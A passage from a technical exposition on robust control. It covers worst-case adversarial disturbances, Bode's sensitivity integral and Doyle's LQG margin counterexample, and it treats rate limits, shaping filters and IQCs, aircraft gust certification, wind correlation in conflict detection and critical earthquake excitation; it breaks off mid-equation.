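At γ² = 100, the controller plays u = −0.33x and the adversary's best reply is w = 0.295x. Together these rules give x(t+1) = 0.967x(t), so from a state of 10 the adversary pushes by 2.95, then 2.85, then 2.76, always in the same direction. If independent noise also disturbs the plant, the correlation between neighbouring pushes is 0.967, higher than the 0.9 of the sticky coin. The adversary keeps no record of its earlier pushes, but they are correlated because each depends on the current state, which is itself correlated over time. The adversary adds to this correlation by slowing the state's return to zero. Without the adversary, the same controller would remove a third of the error at each step.

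On the oscillating plant, the adversary pushes against the plant's value from one step earlier, as the free adversary does, but in proportion to that value. On either plant, it can find the frequency of highest gain just by reacting to the state, without having to compute that frequency.

The adversary may have a fixed energy budget instead of a penalty for each unit of energy it uses. Mannini and Rawlings trace the penalty to the frequency-domain work that George Zames began in the 1980s, which they say also steered later research towards plants that start at zero. One could solve the fixed-budget problem exactly by treating the remaining budget b as an extra state, with b(t+1) = b(t) − w(t)², but computing a value for every combination of state and budget is impractical. Mannini and Rawlings instead find the penalty that corresponds to the budget by solving a one-variable convex problem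 at each step. A budget limits the size of the next disturbance but not its direction, so the adversary can still reverse direction at any time.

Their solution agrees with the linear H-infinity controller only when the state is inside an ellipsoid around zero. Farther out, correcting the existing error accounts for more of the total cost, the matching penalty on disturbance energy rises, and the controller becomes nonlinear. In the scalar example, a higher penalty means gentler control. *Disturbance Attenuation Regulator I-B* (Mannini and Rawlings, 2026) shows that for one class of plants, this solution converges to a steady-state solution from any starting state as the horizon grows. For the remaining plants, it converges only from part of the state space.

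### Bode's integral

A designer might hope to lower the gain at the worst frequency without raising it anywhere else. Hendrik Bode found a limit on this. The sensitivity S(ω) is the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance at frequency ω, compared with the same plant without feedback. Feedback suppresses the disturbance where S is below 1 and amplifies it where S is above 1. In a linear sampled loop whose correction takes at least one step to reach the output,

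average over ω of ln S(ω) = sum of ln |λ| over the unstable modes,

where an unstable mode is a pattern of motion in the plant or controller that grows by a factor |λ| > 1 at each step when the loop is open. If there are none, the average is zero, so any suppression requires amplification elsewhere. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pressing down in one place raises the surface in another.

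In the scalar system, the control law u = −0.1x suppresses disturbances with periods longer than about 20 steps and amplifies faster ones by at most 5 percent. The law u = −x suppresses disturbances with periods longer than 6 steps, but it doubles the effect of a disturbance that reverses at every step, compared with no control. This trade-off is worthwhile if the disturbances are slow, since an integrator hardly responds to fast ones anyway. An adversary, however, can choose its frequency after the designer has chosen the control law.

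Unstable plants make the trade-off worse. If a plant has two modes that each grow by 10.5 percent per step, the average of ln S is at least 0.2. With any controller, feedback then amplifies disturbances by at least 22 percent on a geometric average over all frequencies.

### Doyle's counterexample

An engineer also needs to know how wrong the model can be before the loop becomes unstable. The gain margin is the range of factors by which the actuator's strength can differ from the model, and the phase margin is the extra lag that the loop can tolerate, expressed as an angle. In continuous time, an LQR controller that measures the whole state exactly stays stable if the actuator is half as strong as expected or arbitrarily stronger, and it has a phase margin of at least 60 degrees. Whether LQG, which has to estimate the state, offers any such guarantee was an open question in the 1970s until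 *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that it does not.

The counterexample is a plant with two state variables:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w

The controller measures only x₁, with added noise of intensity 1. The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², and the disturbance w is white noise of intensity σ. The optimal feedback gain is f = 2 + √(4 + q) for both variables, and the optimal filter gain is d = 2 + √(4 + σ). If the actuator is really m times as strong as the model assumes, the loop can be stable only if

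1 + (1 − m)df > 0,

that is, if m is below 1 + 1/(df). For q = σ = 9,600, both gains are 100, so an actuator 0.01 percent too strong makes the loop unstable. Even when q and σ are close to zero, the limit is only about 6 percent. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) gives a version with ten samples a second, in which the actuator's strength must stay between 0.9802 and 1.0007 times its expected value and the phase margin is 0.07 degrees.

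The example is consistent with LQG's optimality under independent noise, because the loop fails when the plant differs from the model. An external disturbance of limited size cannot make a stable linear loop unstable, but a model error can, because it acts like a disturbance that depends on the state. An actuator with strength m adds a push of (m − 1)u(t), where u(t) is computed from the estimated state. In the case with gains of 100, this push is only a ten-thousandth of the control action but is perfectly correlated with it. The adversary in the H-infinity game also pushes in proportion to the state, so the two problems are closely related.

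The small margins also mean that the loop is vulnerable to outside disturbances. In the sampled version, a 0.07 percent increase in strength brings the loop to the edge of instability. At the frequency where this happens, S is therefore about 1/0.0007, or more than 1,000, and a disturbance added to the output would be amplified by that factor. A controller can have such a peak and still be optimal on average because white noise has little power in so narrow a band.

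Robustness to disturbances and robustness to model error are different properties. In the scalar system, the control law u = −0.1x remains stable until the actuator is 20 times as strong as expected. The law u = −x, which is best against the energy-limited adversary, fails at twice the expected strength.

Doyle showed only that this weakness can occur, not how often it does in real designs. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) found a case at LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory. It applied LQG to the system that keeps the detector aligned, and every LQG controller that beat the hand-tuned one on both performance measures had a poor phase margin. To fix this, the paper kept the LQG objective but added an upper bound on an H-infinity norm.

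Fragile plants are also hard to learn from data. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues study a sampled plant inspired by Doyle's, with a parameter σ that sets both the measurement noise and the weight on control. As σ approaches zero, the number of recorded runs needed to get within a given margin of optimal performance grows as σ to the power −3/2. A hundredfold reduction in σ therefore requires about a thousand times as many runs. This lower bound applies to every learning algorithm that produces a fixed linear controller from such data.

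### The price of robustness in ordinary noise

Few plants face either pure noise or a pure adversary. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, combine the two in the model

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t) + δ(t),

where w is independent noise and δ is an adversary's push with average power at most ε. The adversary sees the current noise before it chooses, but it can't see future noise. Lee and colleagues prove that the best controller is still a fixed linear function of the state, u = Kx. It comes from the Riccati equation of the H-infinity game, with the price γ² set so that the adversary uses exactly its permitted power. The worst disturbance is a fixed matrix times (A + BK)x(t) + w(t), which is where the state was about to go. Unlike the LQR controller, the robust one depends on the strength of the noise, because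 the same adversary is a bigger threat when the noise is weak.

For the scalar system with noise of variance 1, the formulas show that at γ² = 190 an adversary with only 4 percent of the noise's average power raises the robust controller's average cost from 10.6 to 22.6. Adding the same power as independent noise would raise it only to 11.0. Under an equally strong attack, the LQR controller's cost would be 24.2. The robust controller's cost is therefore about 7 percent lower than the LQR controller's under attack, but 6 percent higher in ordinary noise. With an adversary three times as powerful as the noise, the cost is about 340 for the robust controller and 590 for the LQR controller, but the robust controller's cost in ordinary noise is then 19.5, nearly double the LQR controller's 10.

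The main results on the trade-off bound this extra cost in ordinary noise from above and below. For a large enough γ, both bounds shrink in proportion to 1/γ⁴. The scalar system behaves the same way, with the extra cost falling from 0.013 to 0.003 when γ² doubles from 1,000 to 2,000. A small amount of robustness therefore adds very little cost in ordinary noise.

The bounds also depend on controllability, which describes how easily the actuators can move the state in each direction. The upper bound grows when some direction is hard to reach. The lower bound grows when disturbances can easily move the controlled plant, especially in directions that the actuators also affect. Both bounds contain large products of constants, so they are more useful for comparing plants than for predicting a cost. Both also assume a fixed penalty γ². *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control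 and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) only conjectures, with support from simulations, that the dependencies are similar under a fixed power budget.

In one simulation in the 2022 paper, the actuator moves the second of two state variables, which moves the first with strength ρ. As ρ increased from 0.3 to 1.2, the gap between the costs of the LQR and robust controllers shrank steadily, as the theory predicts. The costs eventually stopped falling, because a larger ρ also passes disturbances to the first variable more strongly. The 2023 paper extends the model to noisy, incomplete measurements. There, poor controllability and measurements that reveal little about the state compound each other and increase the performance lost to robustness. The controller is also harder to compute, and Lee and colleagues know of no numerical method guaranteed to converge, although theirs works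 well in practice.

The other example in the 2022 paper is a linear model of a Boeing 747's pitch and speed, with four state variables and independent noise of variance 1 in each. The paper compares its controller with an H2 design, an H-infinity design and a mixed design that minimises the H2 norm under a limit on the H-infinity norm. In pure noise, the H2 controller had the lowest cost and the paper's controller came close. When an adversary with average power 0.5, an eighth of the noise's total, was added, the paper's controller did best, as expected, since it was designed for an adversary of exactly that power. A more informative test used noise whose average drifted as sin(0.01t), which takes 628 steps to complete a cycle. None of the four controllers was designed for this disturbance, and the paper's controller again had the lowest cost.

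## Putting physical limits into the disturbance model

An adversary limited only in amplitude or energy can reverse the disturbance from one time step to the next, but few physical sources can. Khaisongkram and Banjerdpongchai (2004), in *An Optimal Control Approach to Compute the Performance of Linear Systems*, give the example of a distillation column. Pipe size limits the feed rate, while the mass of the material and the pump power limit how fast the feed rate can change. They also object to the step signal, a common test disturbance, because it changes infinitely fast at one instant.

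### Limits on amplitude, energy and rate

An amplitude bound requires |w(t)| ≤ M at every step. It represents a source that saturates, such as a valve that can't open any further. It allows any correlation over time, from a constant push to one that reverses at every step.

An energy budget, w(0)² + w(1)² + … ≤ E, can represent a store of energy that runs out. The pushes must eventually fade, but they can follow any pattern until then. The largest deviation they can cause is √E times the plant's H2 norm, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so a budget of 100 can drive the slow plant to 10 × 2.29 = 22.9. To do this, the adversary makes each push proportional to its weight in the final state, so the last three pushes are 3.53, 3.92 and 4.36. For plants with several state variables, *Norms of Signals* shows that the states reachable with one unit of energy form an ellipsoid, which an engineer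 can find by solving a linear matrix equation.

A rate limit requires |w(t+1) − w(t)| ≤ R. *Norms of Signals* gives the example of a large valve driven by a motor with a maximum speed. Large disturbances that satisfy this limit are correlated over time. If a disturbance has average power P, the average product of its values at neighbouring steps is at least P − R²/2. For R = 0.2 and P = 0.5, the autocorrelation between neighbouring steps is therefore at least 0.96. Small disturbances need not be correlated. For example, independent coin flips of +0.1 or −0.1 satisfy the same limit because they never change by more than 0.2.

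An engineer can also limit the energy of the changes in a disturbance. Lane, in *Matching Conditions for Transient Inputs*, computes the peak output under separate energy bounds on a disturbance and on its rate of change, using wind gusts on a turbine as the example. The bound on the rate of change matters far more for some plants than for others. The sequence that drives the slow plant to 22.9 rises gently, and its squared changes up to the last push sum to 1. The oscillating plant's worst sequence of the same energy keeps changing sign, and its squared changes sum to 181.

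### Why a rate limit can't raise the worst case

Limiting how fast a disturbance can change can't raise the worst-case damage, for any controller and any measure of damage, because an adversary without the limit can use every sequence open to one with it. Khaisongkram and Banjerdpongchai use this fact to obtain an upper bound on the damage from rate-limited disturbances.

The same ordering holds if the designer chooses a separate controller for each adversary. The best controller against the free adversary does no worse when the adversary is rate-limited, and the best controller against the rate-limited adversary does at least as well in that case as the first controller. The argument doesn't require a linear plant, and it also covers adversaries that react to the state, as long as both adversaries have the same information.

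A rate limit of 2M or more has no effect, so Liang and colleagues treat the free adversary as a special case of their rate-limited one. For disturbances with several components, the threshold is 2M when both limits use the same norm. If each of three components can vary between −1 and 1 but the rate limit applies to the Euclidean norm of the change, the threshold is 2√3, or about 3.5.

### The slow and oscillating plants under a rate limit

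Suppose M = 1 and R = 0.2. The slow plant's worst disturbance is a constant push, which never changes, so its worst case stays at 10. If the adversary has to start from no push, it needs five steps to build up to 1, so the slow plant passes 9 after 24 steps instead of 22.

The oscillating plant is much less vulnerable. Write b = 0.9025. Its state is

x(t) = w(t−1) − b w(t−3) + b² w(t−5) − b³ w(t−7) + …

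Grouping the terms in pairs gives

x(t) = [w(t−1) − b w(t−3)] + b² [w(t−5) − b w(t−7)] + …

The two pushes in a bracket are two steps apart, so they differ by at most 2 × 0.2. The first bracket equals

(1 − b) w(t−1) + b [w(t−1) − w(t−3)] ≤ (1 − b) + 2b · 0.2.

The same bound applies to every bracket. The factors 1, b², b⁴ and so on sum to 1/(1 − b²), so

x(t) ≤ ((1 − b) + 2b · 0.2) / (1 − b²) = 0.4585 / 0.1855 = 2.47.

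The adversary attains this limit by repeating the pushes 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.8. Each push differs from the next by 0.2, and with the right timing every bracket equals 1 − 0.6b, its largest possible value. This disturbance never changes direction. It is a steady push of 0.8, which contributes 0.42 to the state, plus a ripple of size 0.2 with the plant's own period, which contributes 2.05.

The worst case of 2.47 is only slightly above 2.32, the standard deviation under independent coin flips of +1 or −1. The coin flips take the oscillating plant farther than 2.47 about 29 percent of the time. But they change by 2 about every other step, ten times the permitted rate, so this comparison applies the rate limit to the adversary and not to the noise.

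A fairer comparison uses noise that satisfies both limits. One example is a random walk that moves up or down by 0.2 with equal probability at each step, and stays where it is if the move would take it beyond 1 or −1. In the long run, it spends equal time at each of its 11 levels.

| Disturbance | Slow plant | Oscillating plant |
|---|---|---|
| Free adversary (largest deviation) | 10 | 10.26 |
| Rate-limited adversary (largest deviation) | 10 | 2.47 |
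| Independent coin flips (standard deviation) | 2.29 | 2.32 |
| Random walk within both limits (standard deviation) | 5.34 | 0.46 |

The rate-limited adversary is 4.4 times as harmful as coin flips on the slow plant and 1.1 times as harmful on the oscillating plant. Compared with the random walk, the ratios are 1.9 and 5.4, so the ranking of the two plants reverses. Some of the adversary's advantage over the random walk comes from power, since the random walk has an average power of 0.4, while the adversary uses 1 on the slow plant and 0.66 on the oscillating one. Adjusting for this lowers the ratios to 1.2 and 4.2. At equal power, smooth noise does most of the harm an adversary could do to the slow plant, but it rarely produces the ripple that drives the oscillating plant.

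### The augmented state

A rate limit gives the adversary a memory, because the pushes it can choose now depend on its last one. Most methods for games and optimal control assume that the current state contains everything relevant from the past. An engineer can restore this property by adding the current disturbance to the state. For the slow plant, the augmented state is the pair (x, w), with

x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + w(t)

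w(t+1) = w(t) + d(t).

The adversary now chooses the change d(t), subject to |d(t)| ≤ 0.2 and |w(t+1)| ≤ 1. Its options depend only on the current pair. The same construction works for a model parameter that can drift only slowly.

Each component of the disturbance adds one state variable, so a drone model with nine state variables grows to twelve when it includes a three-dimensional wind. This adds little computation to linear designs, which need only larger matrices. It adds far more to methods that divide the state space into a grid, because using ten values for each of the three wind components multiplies the number of grid points by a thousand.

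Khaisongkram and Banjerdpongchai use the augmented state to find the worst disturbance for linear plants in continuous time. They show that this disturbance is always either at an amplitude limit or changing at its maximum rate. While it stays at a limit, it has the same sign as the plant's impulse response, read backwards from the moment of greatest damage. Between these periods, it may move to the opposite limit, or leave a limit and return to it. The oscillating plant's cycle of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.8 is a discrete version of the second pattern, but it is at the upper limit for only an instant each time.

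A quicker method is to calculate two upper bounds and take the smaller. The first ignores the rate limit and multiplies M by the peak gain. The second uses the step response s:

M × (largest |s| + final |s|) + R × (total distance between s and its final value over time).

For the slow plant, the true worst case is 10, the first bound gives 10, and a discrete version of the second gives 38. For the oscillating plant, the true worst case is 2.47, the first bound gives 10.26, and the discrete version of the second gives 3.5. In the 2004 paper's example, a plant with four state variables, the second bound was tighter when the rate limit was at most about 48 times the amplitude bound per unit of time. At intermediate rate limits, the true worst case was well below both bounds.

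In discrete time, the exact calculation is a linear program. The unknowns are the pushes w(0), w(1), …, the objective is their weighted sum, and the constraints are the amplitude bound on each push and the rate limit on each neighbouring pair. Khaisongkram and Banjerdpongchai (2005) note that the number of non-zero constraint entries grows only in proportion to the number of steps, so large problems remain manageable. They also require the disturbance to start from zero. An adversary can then delay any attack without breaking the rate limit, so the worst case never shrinks as the run gets longer. Their 2004 method lacked this condition and slightly overestimated the worst case.

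The test plant has the transfer function (50 − s²)/((s + 1)(s² + 2s + 50)), where s is the continuous-time frequency variable. With M = R = 1, the linear program with 1,000 time intervals gave a worst-case output of 1.0306, and the continuous-time method gave 1.0328. A constant disturbance of 1 brings the plant's output to 1, while an adversary with no rate limit could bring it to 1.43. The rate limit therefore removes almost all the extra effect the adversary could get by varying the disturbance.

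*Design of Control Systems with Multiple Memoryless Nonlinearities* (Mai, Arunsawatwong and Chuman, 2024) later applied the same limits on input magnitude and slope to design controllers for loops with several nonlinear components.

### Filters that shape the disturbance

Many disturbances reach the plant through something with inertia, such as a body of water or a mass of air. The filters that engineers use to model correlated noise, also known as shaping filters, can represent this inertia. The simplest one is

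w(t+1) = r w(t) + (1 − r) v(t),

where v is the signal that enters the filter and r is between 0 and 1. If v is independent noise, the autocorrelation of w at lag k is r to the power k. If v comes from an adversary with amplitude at most 1, w also stays within 1 and can hold a constant push, but it can follow fast reversals only weakly. The filter's output joins the augmented state, and a filter with more internal variables adds one dimension for each.

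The Dryden turbulence model is a filter of this kind. *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control* (2026) gives the version for wind along the direction of flight, which passes white noise through

H(s) = σ √(2L/(πV)) × 1/(1 + (L/V)s).

Here σ sets the strength of the turbulence, L is its characteristic length and V is the airspeed. The aircraft takes a time L/V to fly that length. With L = 50 metres and V = 10 metres per second, this time is 5 seconds, and gusts sampled ten times a second have a correlation of 0.98 between consecutive samples.

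Filtered Gaussian noise changes smoothly on average, but it has no strict rate limit. In this example the change between samples has a standard deviation of 0.2σ, and it exceeds 0.6σ about once every 37 seconds. A designer who needs a strict limit has to truncate the changes, just as they would truncate Gaussian noise to limit its amplitude.

When an adversary supplies the filter's input, the filter can approximate a rate limit. With r = 0.9, the output changes by 0.1 × (v − w), which is at most 0.2, so every filtered sequence satisfies the running example's two limits. Conversely, the filter can produce any sequence within those limits if its input is v(t) = w(t) + 10 × (w(t+1) − w(t)), whose amplitude is at most 3. The rate-limited worst case is therefore between one and three times the peak gain of the filter and plant together. *Norms of Signals* proves the corresponding result in continuous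 time, using the filter 1/(2s + 1) when the amplitude bound and rate limit are both 1.

The combined peak gain is 10 for the slow plant, which equals the true worst case. For the oscillating plant it is 1.08, which places the worst case within a factor of three, between 1.08 and 3.23. The actual value is 2.47. Boyd and Barratt argue that the filtered figure is good enough when the limits are only approximate and the specification need hold only within a factor of two or so, and it is easier to work with.

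### Disturbances from an exosystem

Some disturbances repeat almost exactly, such as the vibration of an unbalanced rotor or the hum of a power supply. An exosystem is a separate system, with no input of its own, that generates such a disturbance. In Li and Weiss (2026), in *Adaptive Output Regulation of Linear Systems with Unknown Harmonic Exosystems*, it has the form

dw/dt = Sw,

where S is a diagonalizable matrix with all its eigenvalues on the imaginary axis. Its solutions are constants, sine waves and sums of these. The plant receives a linear combination of the components of w. Paunonen and Pohjolainen (2014), in *The Internal Model Principle for Systems with Unbounded Control and Observation*, allow a wider class that also generates polynomials in time. A polynomial such as a steady ramp eventually exceeds any amplitude bound.

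An exosystem restricts the adversary far more than a rate limit does, because the starting values determine the whole sequence. It can still produce the worst disturbance for both example plants. The rule w(t+1) = w(t), started at 1, gives the constant push that drives the slow plant to 10. The rule w(t+2) = −w(t), started with two pushes of 1, gives the cycle of two up and two down that drives the oscillating plant to 10.26. The autocorrelation of these sequences never fades, so a controller given the rule can predict the whole future from one or two values. Augmenting the state adds one dimension for a constant and two for each sine wave.

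An exosystem does not limit how fast the disturbance changes, so a designer with a rate limit must check separately that the disturbance meets it. For example, a sine wave of amplitude 1 changes by at most 0.2 per step at every phase only if its period is longer than about 31 steps. Real disturbances are rarely as regular as a sine wave. Li and Weiss add Gaussian noise to both the plant and the measurements, which leaves part of the disturbance unpredictable.

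### Integral quadratic constraints

An integral quadratic constraint, or IQC, limits a disturbance through an inequality on squared signals, added up over time. It can also relate the disturbance to other signals in the loop, which makes it useful for model errors. *Robust H∞ Observer Design via Finsler's Lemma and IQCs* (2026) uses the form

∫ [q(t); p(t)]ᵀ M [q(t); p(t)] dt ≥ 0, integrated from 0 to T, for every T > 0,

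where q is the signal entering an uncertain component, p is the signal leaving it, and M is now a matrix rather than the amplitude bound. If both signals are scalars and M has λ and −λ on its diagonal, with λ positive, the inequality means that the energy of p up to any time can't exceed that of q. For example, an actuator whose strength is off by at most 10 percent adds an error with at most 1 percent of the control signal's energy.

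The frequency-domain form allows the constraint to be stricter at some frequencies than at others. *Phase Robustness Analysis for Structured Perturbations in MIMO LTI Systems* (2024) gives the main stability theorem for this form. The loop is stable if two conditions hold. First, the loop is well defined and the uncertain component satisfies the IQC when that component is scaled to any strength from zero to full. Second, the known part of the loop satisfies the opposite inequality with some margin at every frequency.

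With the energy constraint above, this only requires the known part to have a gain below 1. In the system behind the slow plant, the gain from an actuator error to the control action is exactly 1, so the theorem guarantees stability if the actuator's strength is between 0 and 2 times its expected value. The true range is 0 to 20 times, much wider than the guaranteed one, because the IQC also covers components that vary over time in the worst possible way, while a mis-scaled actuator has a constant error. Richer choices of M can narrow the set of components the IQC covers.

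An IQC can also describe an outside disturbance. In *IQC characterizations of signal classes*, Jonsson and Megretski (1999) give exact descriptions of white signals and of signals generated by autonomous linear systems such as exosystems. They use these descriptions to find the worst average performance over each class.

An IQC can limit the average rate of change, but that is weaker than a rate limit at every step. Suppose the average squared change can't exceed 0.04, the square of 0.2. The adversary can still reverse its push from +1 to −1 once every 100 steps, because the reversal's squared change of 4 averages to 0.04 over those steps. On the oscillating plant, an adversary with average power 1 can produce nearly the largest output this constraint allows by putting 2 percent of its power into a wave with a period of four steps and the rest into a constant push. The root-mean-square output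 is then 1.54, compared with 10.26 without the constraint.

### Estimating the limits

Manufacturers' data can give good limits when the disturbance comes from a machine, such as a pump or a valve motor, but limits on weather have to come from another source. *Safety-Aware Hybrid Control of Airborne Wind Energy Systems* (2022) bases its bound on the random gusts in a 50-second simulated flight of a tethered aircraft that generates power from the wind. It lets an adversary choose each of the three wind components between −4 and 4 metres per second. This bound may be too loose, because all three components can reach it together and produce a gust of 6.9 metres per second. It may also be too tight, because a longer flight through the same random turbulence would eventually bring stronger gusts.

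Rate limits are harder to estimate because they depend on differences between readings. Suppose a disturbance changes by at most 0.2 per step, but each reading can be wrong by 0.1 in either direction. The readings can then change by up to 0.4 per step. Averaging the readings makes the changes look smaller. A logger that stores four-step averages would record the worst rate-limited disturbance for the oscillating plant as a steady push of 0.8. A steady push of that size moves the plant only to 0.42. The per-step limit also depends on the time between steps, so it doubles if the controller runs half as often.

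*Robust Helicopter Ship Deck Landing With Guaranteed Timing* (2026) presents a controller that adds the disturbance estimate to the state and requires only a bound on the disturbance's amplitude. Earlier controllers that estimate the disturbance during flight needed a bound on how much it changes per step. The paper argues that such a bound may not exist in practice, or may be so large that it makes the predicted performance too pessimistic.

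The cost of an error depends on its direction. A limit that is too loose makes the controller more cautious than necessary, while one that is too tight invalidates the guarantee. For an amplitude bound of 1, the calculated worst case on the two running plants is:

| Rate limit per step | Slow plant | Oscillating plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant push) | 10 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.50 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 2.47 |
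| 0.4 | 10 | 4.42 |
| 1 or more | 10 | 10.26 |

The oscillating plant reaches its full worst case of 10.26 at a rate limit of 1, half the general threshold of 2, because the disturbance cycle 1, 0, −1, 0 is enough to produce it. If the designer assumes a rate limit of 0.1 when the true one is 0.2, the oscillating plant can go 65 percent farther than predicted. An error in the rate limit doesn't affect the slow plant, but a 10 percent higher amplitude bound raises its worst case by 10 percent. On the oscillating plant, with a rate limit of 0.2, a 10 percent higher amplitude bound raises the worst case by only 2 percent, while a 10 percent higher rate limit raises it by 8 percent. It is therefore more useful to measure the amplitude carefully for the slow plant and the rate carefully for the oscillating one.

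## Gusts on aircraft and earthquakes on buildings

In both aircraft certification and earthquake engineering, engineers look for the most harmful disturbance in a limited set. Aviation rules fix the shape of a gust, and engineers vary its length to find the worst case. In critical excitation, a method from earthquake engineering, they instead fix the energy of the ground motion and search for its most harmful shape.

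### Tuned gusts

The US rule for large passenger aircraft is section 25.341 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. In the August 2026 text of eCFR's *§ 25.341 Gust and turbulence loads*, the manufacturer has to calculate the load on each part of the structure as the aircraft flies level through a single vertical or sideways gust. After s feet, the gust speed is

U(s) = (Uds/2) × (1 − cos(πs/H)), for s between 0 and 2H.

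The gust rises smoothly to its peak Uds over the distance H and falls back to zero over the same distance. Manufacturers must try enough values of H between 30 and 350 feet "to find the critical response for each load quantity". The European rule, CS 25.341, uses the same gust. AINonline (2014) reported that the latest US revision was meant to remove differences from the European standards, and that it added no requirements for manufacturers beyond those of European certification.

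The peak speed also depends on H:

Uds = Uref × Fg × (H/350)^(1/6).

At speeds up to the design cruising speed, Uref is 56 feet per second (17 metres per second) at sea level, 44 at 15,000 feet and 20.86 at 60,000 feet, all corrected for air density. The factor Fg depends on the aircraft and rises to 1 at its maximum operating altitude. Because of the sixth root, a gust with H = 30 feet peaks at 66 percent of the speed of one with H = 350 feet.

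The most harmful length depends on how the aircraft vibrates. Suppose that one bending motion of the wing behaves like a weight on a spring without friction, and that the force on it follows the gust. The peak deflection then depends on how long the aircraft takes to cross the gust, compared with the natural period of the bending:

| Crossing time ÷ natural period | Peak deflection ÷ deflection under a steady gust |
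|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 1.07 |

A short gust ends before the wing has moved far, while a long one builds up so slowly that the wing bends little more than it would under a steady load. A long gust also gives the whole aircraft time to rise with the air, which reduces the load. The rule requires the calculation to include this motion.

An aircraft flying at 800 feet per second crosses the rule's gusts in 0.075 to 0.875 seconds. If its wing bends with a period of 0.5 seconds, the worst H is about 200 feet, or nearer 240 once the sixth root is included. An engine mount that vibrates with a period of 0.2 seconds is most vulnerable at less than half that H, so no single gust is the worst for the whole aircraft.

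This adversary is much weaker than a rate-limited one because it chooses only a length and a direction. The rule gives it more freedom for wing-mounted engines, where the manufacturer must also consider a pair of gusts, one vertical and one sideways, tune each length separately, and choose the timing between them that produces the greatest response.

### Continuous turbulence

The same rule requires a second calculation, in which the aircraft flies through random turbulence. Instead of the Dryden model, the rule uses the von Kármán spectrum, which divides the turbulence's power among frequencies as

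Φ(Ω) = (L/π) × [1 + (8/3)(1.339LΩ)²] / [1 + (1.339LΩ)²]^(11/6),

where Ω is the frequency in radians per foot of flight and L is 2,500 feet. At high frequencies the power falls as Ω^(−5/3), which fits measured turbulence better than the Dryden model's Ω^(−2). The Dryden model is easier to simulate because a small linear filter generates it exactly. No such filter produces the fractional power in the von Kármán spectrum, so simulators have to approximate it.

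The manufacturer multiplies this spectrum by the square of the aircraft's gain at each frequency, adds up the products across all frequencies and takes the square root. This gives A, the standard deviation of the load in turbulence of unit strength. The structure must withstand the load of steady flight plus or minus A × Uσ. At speeds up to design cruise, Uσ is Fg times a reference value, which is 90 feet per second at sea level and 79 feet per second from 24,000 feet upwards.

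For aircraft whose response is strongly nonlinear, the rule sets the standard deviation of the turbulence at 40 percent of Uσ, so Uσ corresponds to 2.5 standard deviations. In turbulence of that strength, Gaussian loads on a linear aircraft would fall outside the limits about 1.2 percent of the time. The safety margin comes from assuming very violent turbulence, with a standard deviation of up to 36 feet per second at sea level, rather than from calculating the worst case.

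The FAA (1994), the US regulator, asked an advisory committee whether the turbulence requirement should be revised or removed given the proposed tuned gust. Both requirements remain in the rule, and they catch different weaknesses. A single one-minus-cosine push of any length with a peak of 1 can't move the oscillating plant beyond 1, because it never reverses. Independent coin flips of the same amplitude give that plant a standard deviation of 2.32. An aircraft with a lightly damped vibration may pass the gust test and still shake badly in turbulence, where each gust adds to the motion left by earlier ones. The gust search also stops at 350 feet, while the turbulence contains much longer waves. But the turbulence calculation averages over random timing and can understate the load from one sharp, isolated gust.

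### Two aircraft in the same wind

In air traffic control, the wind's correlation matters in space as well as time. Two aircraft are in conflict if they come closer than the rules allow. Controllers' software estimates the probability of a conflict from the planned routes and the uncertainty in the wind. *Effect of Wind Correlation on Aircraft Conflict Probability* (Chaloulos and Lygeros, 2007) studies how that probability depends on the wind's correlation.

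Glover and Lygeros (2004), in *A Stochastic Hybrid Model for Air Traffic Control Simulation*, estimated the wind's statistics from US weather data and simulated pairs of aircraft on a simple flight plan for 20 minutes. The two aircraft had independent winds in one set of simulations and correlated winds in another.

| Standard deviation after 20 minutes | Independent winds | Correlated winds |
|---|---|---|
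| Separation between the aircraft | 5,000 m | 305 m |
| Average position of the two aircraft | 5,250 m | 7,120 m |

If each aircraft's position error has variance σ² and the two errors have correlation ρ, their difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ) and their average has variance σ²(1 + ρ)/2. A shared wind pushes both aircraft off schedule in the same direction, which makes ρ positive, so their separation is easier to predict than if the errors were independent, but their average position is harder to predict.

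The position errors are so large because the wind persists. The simulated aircraft do not adjust their speed to make up lost time, so errors along the route accumulate as in an integrator. Glover and Lygeros tune their model using a wind standard deviation of 8 metres per second. A wind of that strength would produce an error of 9,600 metres if it stayed constant for 20 minutes, but only about 2,100 metres if a new value were drawn independently every minute.

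Whether correlation raises or lowers the risk depends on the planned separation. Suppose the separation is normally distributed and a conflict means coming within 5 nautical miles (9.26 kilometres). For aircraft due to pass 12 kilometres apart, the conflict probability is 29 percent using the standard deviation for independent winds and practically zero using the standard deviation for correlated winds. If the planned separation is 8 kilometres, correlation instead raises the probability from 60 percent to nearly 100 percent. Glover and Lygeros conclude that software which ignores correlation will raise unnecessary alarms. They add that the effect depends on the geometry of the flight plans, so the figure of 305 metres does not apply to every pair of aircraft.

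Software can also use a wind model that includes the correlation. *Data-Driven Probabilistic Methodology for Aircraft Conflict Detection Under Wind Uncertainty* (de la Mota, Cerezo-Magaña and colleagues, 2024) treats a set of alternative weather forecasts as samples of correlated random processes, then expresses the wind as a sum of fixed patterns with uncorrelated random weights.

### The worst earthquake of a given energy

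Engineers usually test a building design against past earthquakes or a statistical model of future ones. Drenick (1970), in *Model-Free Design of Aseismic Structures*, proposed designing instead for the least favourable ground motion, later known as the critical excitation. Drenick (1976), in *Minimax Procedures for Specifying Earthquake Motion*, gave a statistical reason for this approach. Failures are rare, so their probability depends on the extreme tails of a distribution, where data are scarcest.

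For a building that responds linearly, the deflection at time T is

y(T) = ∫ h(T − τ) a(τ) dτ, integrated from 0 to T,

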